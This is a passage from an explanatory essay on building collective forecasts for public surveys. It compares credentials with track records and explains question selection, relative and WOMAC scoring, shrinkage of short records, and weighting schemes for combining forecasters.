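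| Published work on the topic | It did not help, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 5% of the average error |
| Experience of research with the same online workforce | It made no difference |

PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics. Academics with higher rank or more citations seemed to be less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant once DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together. It is therefore more certain that these academics were no better than that they were worse. The forecasters had predicted that highly cited academics would be significantly more accurate than the rest.

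All 208 academics already had strong credentials, and each had some connection to DellaVigna, Pope or both. The results therefore show that further credentials make little difference among qualified people, not that qualified people are no better than anyone else. On one measure, DellaVigna and Pope found that undergraduates predicted the scores somewhat less accurately than the academics did, business students did clearly worse, and online workers did much worse.

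This advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope checked whether people had put the 15 versions in the right order. Individuals in every group did about equally well, with a typical correlation of 0.4 between the predicted and actual rankings. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual one, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Many online workers had underestimated how hard people would try, and a quarter of them predicted an overall average at least 200 points too low. This hurt their accuracy scores but not their rankings. The academics were therefore better at predicting how many points people would score, but not at predicting which versions would work best.

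Past accuracy was more informative than any credential. Among non-experts, people whose forecast for one simple pay-based version was 100 points closer to the truth were, on average, about 30 points closer for the other versions. Among academics, the difference was only 9 points.

DellaVigna and Pope then used this early accuracy, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students. They fitted the selection formula to some forecasters and applied it to others, to avoid choosing winners with hindsight. Individually, the chosen students did about 15% better than the academics. Using the same approach, they also found a group of online workers who were about as accurate as the academics. Selecting among the academics themselves led to a smaller improvement.

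These results favour track records, but the students' lead did not come from past accuracy alone, and the selected group included PhD students, who were already as good as the academics. Also, all 15 forecasts concerned the same task, so anyone who thought the workers would press slowly would have been wrong repeatedly. Part of what carried over from one version to another may have been that belief rather than a general lack of skill. Consistent with this, early accuracy was a weaker predictor of how well people ranked the versions.

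### A hundred projects

Evidence from many studies is less open to this objection. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. People who were accurate in one study also tended to be accurate in others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" among them. A mistaken belief about one task cannot easily explain accuracy across studies. However, all the projects were in social science, so the finding does not show that the same people would predict epidemics or wars well.

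Practice alone did not seem to be enough to make forecasters more accurate. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not. More confident forecasters were less accurate, but in the button-pressing study, confident students and online workers had tended to predict scores more accurately. Since the relationship between confidence and accuracy ran in opposite directions in two large studies, confidence is a poor basis for weights, which is a problem for any consensus built on self-rated competence.

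### Tetlock's 284 experts

The best-known evidence against relying on credentials comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. The main result, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) summarises it, is that they predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. Tetlock's later book on superforecasters largely rejects the conclusion many readers drew, that the average expert was no better than random guessing.

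The study shows that political experts could lose to a simple formula, but not that they would lose to amateurs with good records. A review called *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* gives this as a reason to set the study aside, since nobody had yet identified a group of skilled amateur forecasters.

Specialist knowledge seems to help with some political questions. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed judgements that people made in 1988 and 1997 about events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

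Differences in feedback may explain part of this variation between subjects. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, concluded that experts often give poor probabilities in fields where a lack of background data or information about outcomes makes it hard to learn. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Elena, the nurse, has learned a great deal about patients over thirty winters, but she may never have compared a forecast of national flu admissions with the final figure.

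### An argument for sidestepping the definition

The case for using track records can be written as a short argument.

1. People who are likely to forecast more accurately should have more influence on the collective forecast.
2. A survey can score past forecasts without first deciding who is an expert.
3. People who forecast well on past questions tend to forecast well on new ones.
4. Therefore, a survey can give more influence to people who are likely to be accurate without deciding who is an expert.

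Premise 1 is reasonable if the aim is an accurate forecast. It is less suitable if a government wants to know what ordinary people expect, perhaps because their expectations affect how much they spend.

Even when accuracy is the aim, the best individual forecasters do not always add the most. DeGroot gives an extreme example with two advisers who only say 25% or 75%. The table shows what happens on 16 typical occasions.

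| First adviser | Second adviser | Occasions | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1 | Always |
| 25% | 75% | 3 | Never |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | Never |
| 75% | 75% | 9 | Always |

Both advisers are well calibrated. When either says 25%, the event happens on one occasion out of four, and when either says 75%, it happens on nine out of twelve. Each has a mediocre Brier score of about 0.19, yet anyone who hears both can predict perfectly, because the event happens exactly when they agree. Real advisers' forecasts will not combine this well. But a third person with a Brier score of 0.10 would look better than either adviser and still be less useful than the pair, and nobody could tell this from their individual track records.

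Premise 2 is true, but scoring involves other decisions that people can dispute, such as whether to use the Brier score or the log score, neither of which is simply the correct one. Suppose Irene and Jakob forecast the same ten events, nine of which happen. Irene says 99% every time and Jakob says 75%. Irene has the better Brier score, at 0.098 to Jakob's 0.113. Jakob has the better log score, at −0.40 to Irene's −0.47, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

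The choice of questions can matter just as much. In the next example, an economist's and a nurse's average Brier scores depend on the subject.

| Questions | Economist | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Economic questions only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Health questions only | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 80% economic, 20% health | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 20% economic, 80% health | 0.22 | 0.12 |

An economist gets more influence when most of the questions are about economics, and a nurse gets more when most are about health. If a committee of economists writes the survey, credentials can affect the result even though nobody assigns them a weight. Someone also has to decide whether ambiguous events happened.

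With track records, people therefore argue about the procedure rather than about whose forecasts deserve more weight. This is still better, because the organisers can publish the questions and the scoring rule before anyone knows whom they will favour, whereas if they gave professors double weight, everyone would know immediately who gains.

People who know nothing might also find a way to look like experts. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, proved that contracts based on predictions can distinguish experts from non-experts if expertise is the ability to acquire information and refine one's beliefs, rather than what one knows at the start. This is encouraging for surveys that give people time to look things up, although a survey's weights work differently from a contract.

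Premise 3 has the least certain support. The button-pressing study shows that accuracy carries over within one experiment, and the hundred projects show that it carries over between social science studies. Neither shows whether someone good at predicting inflation will also be good at predicting flu. The results on nuclear weapons and borders suggest that specialists' advantage varies even within international politics. It would be safer to give Hugo extra influence on health questions, where he has a record, than on every question in the survey. But separate records for each subject contain fewer questions, which makes it harder to distinguish skill from luck.

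The conclusion follows if all three premises hold. Even then, credentials could still improve predictions about who will be accurate, especially when track records are short.

### What credentials still offer

Experts as a group are often more accurate than the public. In the German study of school spending, the economists' error was less than half the public's, and DellaVigna and Pope's academics predicted scores better than undergraduates, business students or online workers did. A survey that ignored credentials in its first year would lose this advantage.

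In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 86 teams of social scientists received past data on a social trend and predicted it month by month for a year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But scientists with expertise in the subject did better than the others. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers found that publications on a topic contributed to accuracy, while confidence did not.

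This conflicts with DellaVigna and Pope's finding that having written about a topic made no difference. The reason may be that specialists in a social trend know its history and what has changed it before, whereas few people had relevant experience of what would make online workers press two keys faster. So publications on the exact subject may be worth considering when the subject has a long history of data. General prestige is probably worth much less.

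Credentials are also available when records are not. A new disease or technology may raise urgent questions before anyone has a record of predicting it. Grundmann objects more broadly that track records have "very tight limitations" as a way for laypeople to identify experts. Many disciplines do not make predictions of the right kind, and many predictions concern laboratory results that laypeople cannot check or even understand. Grundmann recommends that laypeople trust people who have been selected through scientific training, competition and criticism, and follow the consensus among them, unless they find signs that science is not working properly.

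Some of these limitations are less serious for an organised survey. Its staff can ask specialists to confirm a laboratory result, so participants and readers do not have to check it. Grundmann lists biology and politics among the disciplines that do not predict, but his own examples of checkable predictions include the course of a pandemic, and the Good Judgment Project scored thousands of people's forecasts of political events. His objection is stronger for history and philosophy, where few claims have an outcome on a fixed date.

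His preference for consensus also has a weakness. He accepts that agreement is good evidence only if experts are reliable and judge independently, but he thinks they typically are and do. The Philadelphia survey of professional economists suggests that this is not true of economic forecasting, because the forecasters shared most of their error. Unlike a count of how many experts agree, scores show how large the collective error has been.

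For a new subject, the survey could start by weighting forecasters by what is known about similar people, perhaps giving somewhat more weight to specialists who have published on it, and shift to their track records as questions are settled. How quickly it should shift depends on how many questions each person has answered and how closely the old questions resemble the new ones. In a fast epidemic, forecasts from the first few months might have to be weighted almost entirely by credentials and records from other diseases.

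Expertise also covers more than prediction. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* (Aligica and Herritt, 2009) describes Helmer's view that prediction and explanation have different requirements, so someone can be good at one and not the other. Hugo might correctly give a 90% chance of a severe flu season by noticing that such seasons often follow a bad winter in the southern hemisphere. If the ministry then asks which age groups to vaccinate first, or what closing schools for two weeks would do, his record is little help, because nobody has scored him on the effects of interventions. Greta may know why the virus spreads faster among children, and Elena may know which wards will run short of staff.

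The ministry could test some of this knowledge by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the expected number of admissions with and without school closures. But it would only see the outcome of the policy it chose, unless it ran an experiment or closed schools in only some districts. For many decisions it will therefore have to judge explanations directly, and people who can give good ones are worth consulting even if their forecasting scores are ordinary. That is a reason to ask Greta and Elena for advice, but not to give extra weight to their forecasts of hospital admissions.

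## Choosing the questions and scoring each forecaster

Before the health ministry can rely on Hugo's record, somebody has to write the questions he is scored on and compare his scores with those of people who answered other questions on other days. Both steps affect who looks skilled. Luck also has a large effect on a short record, and some participants will look for ways to raise their scores without forecasting any better.

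### Writing and drawing the questions

Two strangers who read a question after its deadline should agree on the answer, so the question has to state the event, the date and the source that will settle it. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) gives two good examples from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One asked whether the World Health Organization would declare an international public health emergency before 1 September 2018, with the organization's own statements as the source. The other asked for the closing price of gold on 5 September 2018, with the London Bullion Market Association as the source.

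The rules also have to deal with awkward cases in advance. Statistical offices often revise figures for economic growth, so a question about growth should name the release that counts. If a source stops publishing, the safest course is to cancel the question for everyone, because staff who pick a replacement after the deadline could favour some forecasters, even by accident. When a yes-or-no question concerns a number, such as whether unemployment will exceed 4.5%, a fixed rule should set the threshold, for example at the latest published value. Otherwise the organisers could make the survey easier by choosing thresholds that unemployment is very unlikely to cross.

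Forecasting usually gets easier as a question's settlement date approaches, so the mix of horizons should stay the same from year to year. For instance, half of the questions could settle in three months and the other half in one year. Questions that settle decades from now can't help anyone build a track record in time. The organisers should also publish a list of fields and the share of questions each will get. An invented panel of 200 questions might look like this.

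| Field | Questions | Repeated every year | New each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Health | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Politics and conflict | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Science and technology | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Environment | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The repeated questions keep their wording and source, and only the dates change. Without them, a difference between two years could reflect different questions. The new questions matter because some participants might study only the 80 recurring statistics. Few people would answer 200 questions carefully, so the survey could give each person a random 40 in the same proportions. Random selection also prevents people from building a record entirely on their favourite subject.

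There is no single correct set of shares. A country that cares more about health than technology could reasonably choose different shares, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results and then keeps to them.

### When the news chooses the questions

The reader who replied to Gooen's essay suggested taking questions from newspapers so that forecasters could not pick easy ones. But editors would then be choosing the questions, and they prefer unusual events.

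Changing how a survey chooses its questions can make the public appear to have learned a great deal when it has learned nothing. Suppose the number of burglaries in a city varies randomly from year to year, with no trend. If a survey asks every January whether there will be fewer burglaries than last year, the answer is yes half the time. Newspapers are more likely to discuss burglary after a bad year, so the organisers might switch to asking only when last year's figure was the highest in five years. The answer is then yes five times in six, because the coming year has only a one in six chance of being the worst of the six. Someone who always answers 50% to the first survey has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (on the 0 to 1 scale), and someone who always answers 5/6 to the second improves on that with 0.14, though neither knows anything about the causes of burglary.

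Taking questions from the news can also reward a habit of giving low probabilities. Suppose a survey asks about 100 resignations, coups and bankruptcies that journalists think might happen, and 10 of them do. A participant who says 10% to everything scores 0.09, which looks excellent. If the participant keeps saying 10% on ordinary questions, where the answer is yes half the time, the score will be 0.41, much worse than saying 50% throughout. By then the survey may have given the participant a large weight.

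The organisers could avoid most of this by listing the statistics and scheduled events in each field that meet their rules, then drawing questions from each field's list at random. Governments will still want collective forecasts about whatever is in the news, so the survey could include some topical questions but leave them out of both the track records and the yearly result.

### An example of a panel

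In 2022 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, began collecting predictions of 30 measures from Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on long-run global trends. The measures include child mortality, carbon dioxide emissions, deaths from terrorism, the cost of sequencing a human genome, trust in government and the number of chickens slaughtered for meat. Forecasters predicted the value of each measure 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead.

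Metaculus, Our World in Data and the project's funders chose nine fields, including global violence, climate change and animal welfare. They looked for measures with recent data, global scope and a single trend line, and preferred those for which both short-term and long-term forecasts would be interesting. Metaculus then ranked the candidates and made sure every field had at least one measure in the top 15. A public tournament covered all 30 questions. About 20 "Pro Forecasters" also answered 20 of these questions, with at least 10 Pros answering each one. To qualify as a Pro, a forecaster needed a score in the top 2% on the platform, forecasts on at least 75 settled questions across several subjects, a year's experience and a history of explaining forecasts.

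This is a good model for the core questions that a survey repeats. The same questions can be asked every year with new dates, and past data provide a simple forecast to beat. The survey can also cover topics such as child mortality whether or not they are in the news.

The list of questions reflects particular interests, because one selection criterion was relevance to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and to research on the very long term. Measures such as life expectancy usually change slowly, which makes most one-year forecasts easy. A single shock such as a pandemic can affect many of the 30 questions at once, so they provide less information than 30 unrelated questions would. The public tournament attracted only 19 forecasters per question on average, from a community of more than 2,000. Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy only on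 the one-year and three-year forecasts, and rewarded comments for the longer horizons.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

A forecaster who answers only easy questions will have a lower (better) average Brier score than an equally skilled one who answers hard questions. The usual remedy is a relative score, which is the difference between a forecaster's error and other people's error on the same question and day. A positive score means the forecaster's error was larger. Relative scores still reward honesty, because in a large survey one person's answer barely changes the figure it is compared with.

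Cultivate Labs, whose software runs the public platform Good Judgment Open, uses a score of this kind. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) describes the three steps of the calculation.

1. For each day on which a person has a forecast in place, calculate its Brier score and subtract the median score of everyone with a forecast that day.
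2. Average these gaps over the person's days.
3. Multiply the result by the share of the question's days that the person covered.

The third step rewards people for making good forecasts early, but it has an unwelcome effect on bad forecasts. Schuler and his co-authors show this with four people who forecast an event that happens on the third day. They propose a "Quality Score" that gives later errors more weight and treats every missing day as the worst possible forecast. The table uses the 0 to 2 scale for Brier scores, and lower is better in the last three columns.

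| Day 1 forecast | Day 2 forecast | Average Brier score | Cultivate's score | Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.125 | −0.50 | 0.125 |
| None | 75% | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.125 | 0.50 | 1.125 |
| None | 25% | 1.125 | 0.25 | 1.49 |

The last two people make the same mistake, but the one who ignored the question on the first day gets a better score from Cultivate. The Quality Score corrects this, because the person who forecast on the second day had more information, which makes the mistake less excusable.

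But scoring a missing forecast as the worst possible one is too harsh for a survey of the public, because the track records would partly measure how much free time people have. A nurse who misses a question while working nights would get the same score as somebody who was certain of the wrong answer. Anybody could also cut the penalty from 2 to 0.5 by entering 50% on every question, and those forecasts would be uninformative.

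A yearly survey can avoid much of the problem by collecting all answers within the same two weeks. A skipped question can then add nothing to that person's record. This is not quite neutral, because people tend to skip subjects on which they expect to do worse than others. The damage is limited as long as they keep skipping those subjects and the survey keeps separate records by field.

Some researchers also divide each gap by the spread of scores on the question. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe such standardised scores as a way to allow for differences in difficulty. Standardising prevents a few questions with enormous errors from dominating a record, but it can also magnify trivial differences. If nearly everyone gives between 97% and 99% to an event that happens, a person who said 97% could get a poor standardised score for a tiny error.

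### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Another weakness of relative scores is that they depend on who else answers, because a weak group is easier to beat than a strong one. In the next example, four people answer an easy set of questions, a hard set or both.

| Forecaster | Brier score, easy set | Brier score, hard set | Average gap from the mean on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi | 0.10 | – | −0.03 |
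| Lena | – | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Marta | – | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Nils | 0.16 | 0.26 | +0.055 |

Kofi has a lower Brier score than Lena and a slightly better relative score. But Kofi was compared only with Nils, while Lena's group also included Marta, who is very good. Nils answered both sets of questions, so it is fairer to compare Kofi and Lena with him. Kofi's score was 0.06 better than Nils's and Lena's was 0.10 better, which suggests that Lena is the stronger forecaster by 0.04.

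With thousands of people and hundreds of questions, a computer can make all such comparisons at once. Item response models do this by estimating everyone's skill and every question's difficulty together. Psychologists developed them for educational tests, where a correct answer to a hard question may reveal more than a correct answer to an easy one. The version in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* is

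accuracy = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)*e*^(−*b*₂*t*) + *λθ* + error.

Accuracy here is a Brier score rescaled so that higher is better, and *t* is the time left until the question settles. The first part of the formula is the accuracy of an average forecaster. It starts near *b*₀ when the deadline is far away and moves to *b*₁ as the deadline arrives, at a speed that depends on *b*₂. The person's skill is *θ*, and *λ* is how strongly skill matters on that question. One good forecast can be quite informative about the person's skill when *λ* is large, but the result barely affects anyone's estimated skill when *λ* is close to zero, as for a coin toss.

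However, ordinary participants cannot check the calculation. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu also tried a simpler model that adjusts for timing and difficulty but assumes that every question is equally informative about skill. It ran in seconds, while the item response model could take an hour or more, and the two predicted about equally well who would be accurate on new questions. The simpler model may be better for a public index.

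### How well past scores predict later ones

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* is one of the best tests of whether scores carry over to new questions. It covers two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition that had different kinds of participants. In each season, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu compared people's scores on the half of the questions that settled first with their scores on the other half.

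| | First season (2018) | Second season (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average number of questions per person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between halves, standardised score | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Correlation, adjusting for timing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation, item response model | 0.36 | 0.66 |

These correlations are too high to be luck, but not high enough to identify the best forecasters with confidence. They were higher in the second season, probably in part because people answered about four times as many questions.

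The study also tested how soon a track record becomes more useful than participants' scores on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Past performance became the better predictor of later accuracy after only 20 questions had settled, but this measure included how often people forecast as well as how accurate they were. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did until about 40 questions had settled, presumably because people who kept revising their forecasts were more engaged. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a week, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

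In a stricter check, the researchers built prediction formulas on earlier questions and applied them to later ones. Formulas based on the tests alone had a correlation of about 0.2 with later accuracy in both seasons. Formulas based on past performance reached 0.41 among the volunteers and 0.55 among the paid workers, and adding the tests did not improve these correlations. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) also describes past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy.

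Nearly all the questions were about geopolitics and settled within months, so the results may not extend to other subjects. In their literature review, Atanasov and Himmelstein report that among Tetlock's 284 political experts, performance inside and outside a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. This is some support for giving people a little extra influence outside the field of their record, but even outside their specialties, these experts were forecasting politics and economics.

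The review also gives a reason to be careful with the highest correlations. When researchers randomly split the questions that 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters had answered, with about 21 in each half, the correlation between the halves was 0.75. The correlation between final rankings from one season to the next was only 0.37 in one pair of seasons and 0.44 in another. Part of the drop may come from the difference in methods, but the lower figures are closer to the task in a yearly survey, which is to predict next year's accuracy from this year's.

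### Separating skill from luck

Suppose a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.04 better than other people's on the same questions. Some of this lead is probably luck. How much depends on how widely skill varies among forecasters, how noisy the score on a single question is, and how many questions the person has answered.

For illustration, let true skill vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.03 (on the 0 to 1 scale), and let luck on one question have a standard deviation of 0.25. Over *n* independent questions, the variance of the average luck is 0.25²/*n*. The reliability of the record is the share of the variation between people that comes from skill:

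reliability = 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.25²/*n*).

After 50 questions the reliability is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00125), or about 42%. The best estimate of the person's true lead is the observed lead multiplied by the reliability. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every record towards the average.

| Questions answered | Reliability | Estimated true lead if the observed lead is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
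| 10 | 13% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 42% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 59% | 0.024 |
| 200 | 74% | 0.030 |
| 500 | 88% | 0.035 |

The calculation gives the same result as adding about 69 imaginary questions to each forecaster's record and assuming they did exactly as well as the average on all of them. Ten real answers therefore have little effect on a forecaster's score, while 500 largely determine it.

Even the shrunken estimate is uncertain. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, a forecaster with a lead of 0.04 after 50 questions still has a 23% chance of being worse than average. With the same lead after 200 questions, the chance is about 3%.

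Shrinkage matters most at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people answer 50 questions each, and luck gives their average scores a standard deviation of 0.035. The luckiest person will typically be more than three standard deviations above the mean, a lead of about 0.11. Giving this person a large weight would reward only chance, so the weights should start from shrunken leads rather than observed ones.

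The formula assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the others. If 50 questions fall into 10 groups of five, and all the questions in a group depend entirely on the same event, such as a recession, the record is only as reliable as one with 10 questions. That is another reason to spread the panel across fields.

The figures of 0.03 and 0.25 are assumptions, and each survey should estimate its own. A simple check is to correlate the two halves of people's records, which gives the reliability of one half if skill stays constant. The paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition answered roughly 27 questions in each half. The formula gives a reliability of 0.28 for that many questions, but the actual correlations were 0.54 to 0.66. Skill seems to have varied more among these workers than in the example, or their scores were less noisy. Shrinking their records as heavily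 as the table suggests would be a mistake.

### Prizes, copying and skipping

A prize for first place can encourage forecasters to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 100 people all believe that each of five unrelated events has an 80% chance of happening, and only the person with the best total score wins a prize. If everyone reports honestly, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a tiebreak draw. If one person instead reports 100% for every event, that person wins outright when all five happen, which has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Exaggerating worsens the person's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20 but makes them about 33 times as likely to win the prize.

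Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which everyone's honest forecasts lie close together but the outcome will probably be far above or far below them. Someone who reports a number just above or just below everyone else's raises their chance of winning to nearly 50%, however many people take part.

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their score, as DellaVigna and Pope did with their randomly chosen forecasters. A survey that uses scores only to set weights also avoids the problem, unless people compete to top a public ranking. Another option is to hold a lottery on each question, with better odds for better forecasts. This makes honesty the best strategy, but the number of questions needed to find the best forecaster grows much faster with the number of participants. Going from 100 to 10,000 honest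 participants roughly doubles the number of questions needed in an ordinary contest and multiplies the number needed in the lottery by about 200. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no major competition that has used the lottery.

Participants who can see the collective forecast can also copy it, which will usually earn them a good score and more influence without adding any information. Hiding the collective forecast until everyone has answered removes most of the opportunity, although people can still copy from a prediction market or a friend. Organizers can also measure each person's contribution, meaning how much including that person improves or worsens the collective forecast. If four people say 60% and the event happens, a fifth who copies them contributes nothing, while a fifth who says 90% raises the average to 66% and improves its Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.12.

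When organisers publish plain average Brier scores, forecasters can improve theirs by skipping hard questions. This mostly stops working with relative scores, since everyone else also does badly on hard questions.

### WOMAC

WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", is a method for running forecasting contests that reduces the effect of any one chance outcome on who wins. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that an outcome is a poor guide to how good a forecast was. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. WOMAC instead compares the forecast with an estimate of what the best forecasters thought. It scores one person on one question as follows.

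1. Set aside all of that person's forecasts, and set aside the question.
2. Use the outcomes of the other questions to find the most accurate of the other participants.
3. Average those participants' forecasts on the question that was set aside. This average is the reference.
4. Record the squared gap between the person's forecast and the reference.
5. Repeat for every question and add up the gaps, then do the same for everyone else. The lowest total wins.

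In the example above, the reference might be 4%. The forecaster who said 6% would then have a squared gap of only 0.0004, even though the event happened.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a public contest in which 1,683 people answered 50 questions, and on 304 people and 58 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them, and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on 10 other questions. On both data sets, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy better than ordinary scores did. A reference that averaged the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of participants worked best, though the exact share made little difference.

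A survey with less noise needs fewer questions. In the earlier shrinkage example, halving the noise from 0.25 to 0.125 would make 50 questions as informative as 200. Survey designers shouldn't count on a gain that large, but a smaller one would still help when participants answer only 40 questions a year.

The evidence that WOMAC discourages exaggeration is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when a contest scores people against the true probabilities and several other conditions hold. This means that nobody gains by exaggerating if everyone else is honest. But WOMAC only estimates those probabilities. Old data cannot show how people would have behaved under different rules, so somebody would have to run a contest to find out.

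It can also penalise a person who knows more than the best forecasters. Suppose the best forecasters average 10% on events that happen 40% of the time. A better-informed outsider who says 40% has a squared gap of 0.09 from the reference, while someone who repeats 10% has a gap of zero. Ordinary scoring would favour the outsider, with an expected Brier score of 0.24 against 0.33. If there are enough such outsiders, their good results will eventually bring them into the reference group, but a single outsider will keep getting worse scores than people who repeat the reference. A survey could reduce this risk by using WOMAC alongside ordinary scores. It should always score the collective forecast against what happened, because otherwise it would measure agreement rather than learning.

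### Newcomers without a record

Even before anyone has a record, a survey can estimate who is likely to be accurate by comparing people's forecasts with one another.

The easiest method treats the collective forecast as if it were the outcome and scores people by their squared distance from it. If individual errors are unrelated, the average will be close to the truth, and people close to the average will tend to be accurate. More elaborate methods estimate how often the crowd is wrong and correct for it, or check whether a person's answers rise and fall with others' across many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.44 between people's distance from the consensus on one set of questions and their Brier scores on another. That is about as high as the correlation between people's rankings in successive seasons of the Good Judgment Project, although the studies are not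 directly comparable.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five such methods on 14 collections of forecasts. They ranked people without using any outcomes, then averaged the forecasts of the top 10% on each question, or of the top 10 people if that was more. All Brier scores here are on the 0 to 2 scale. Individuals in the top 5% averaged about 0.30, compared with 0.45 for everyone, so the rankings clearly contained information about accuracy. Across the 14 collections, the selected groups' average forecasts scored between 0.22 and 0.23, compared with 0.29 for a simple average of everyone's forecasts.

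The gains were small in the three collections from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people had answered fewer questions, and in one of these the simple average was slightly better than all five methods. The methods failed most clearly in a collection with 20 forecasters and 90 questions. The simple average scored 0.47 there, while the selected groups scored between 0.52 and 0.54, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The majority had been wrong on 38% of these questions, which may have led the methods to favour the wrong people. That cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the methods still helped in another collection where the majority was wrong even more often.

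The theory behind these methods assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on the methods when people discuss their answers beforehand, or when the forecasters are computer models trained on similar data. In the German study of school spending, scoring people against the public's average answer would have given a perfect mark to someone who said 47% and ranked someone who knew the right answer, 77%, near the bottom.

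Tests are less vulnerable to this, since they do not depend on anyone's forecasts. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, scores on a set of number puzzles correlated with accuracy at about 0.15 to 0.18 among the volunteers and 0.30 among the paid workers. Education predicted accuracy only among the volunteers, perhaps because just 11% of the paid workers had a degree. The first season's full set of tests had 106 items and took 51 minutes, too long for most surveys, but a 36-item version was nearly as informative.

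If people can update their answers, the way they do so can also help indicate how accurate they are. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, forecasters who revised often were more accurate than others, and those who made large revisions were less accurate.

Test results can set the starting point for shrinkage. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.2 with true skill, and skill has a standard deviation of 0.03 as before. A newcomer who scores one standard deviation above average on the test then starts with an expected lead of 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.006. If the newcomer's observed lead after 50 questions is 0.04, the estimate is about 0.020, compared with 0.017 for someone with the same record and no test. After 500 questions, the two estimates would differ by less than 0.001.

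## Turning track records into weights and a combined forecast

Suppose a survey's organisers estimate, after shrinkage, that one participant's Brier score is 0.02 better than another's. They still have to decide how much more weight to give the better forecaster. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on combining forecasts and found no consensus on the best method.

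Most methods produce a weighted average:

collective forecast = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Each *p* is one person's probability, each *w* is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

### Keeping only the top scorers

The easiest method is to rank people by their shrunken scores, keep the best few and average their forecasts equally. A mistake in the ranking does little harm, because someone who belongs in 60th place but slips into a group of 50 has only a fiftieth of the influence. The drawback is the sharp cut-off, because the person in 51st place has no influence but may be just as good as the person in 50th.

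A smaller group's average has more noise, since fewer errors balance out, but it may have less bias. Selection helps most when the forecasters left out tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose five good forecasters share a bias of 3 points, another 45 people share a bias of 10 points in the same direction, and everyone's noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the five and 20 for the others. The expected squared error (squared bias plus remaining noise) is 9 + 20 = 29 for the top five and 86.5 + 7.4 = 93.9 for all fifty. If nobody were biased, the errors would be 20 and 7.4, so it would be better to keep everyone.

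*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* tested selection on fantasy soccer, in which millions of people pick real English Premier League players and earn points when those players do well. Smaller groups chosen by past results went on to beat the full crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) also found that small elite crowds predicted better than larger ones.

### Contribution weights

Individual scores do not show who merely repeats what the crowd already knows, so Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight each person by their contribution to the crowd's forecast.

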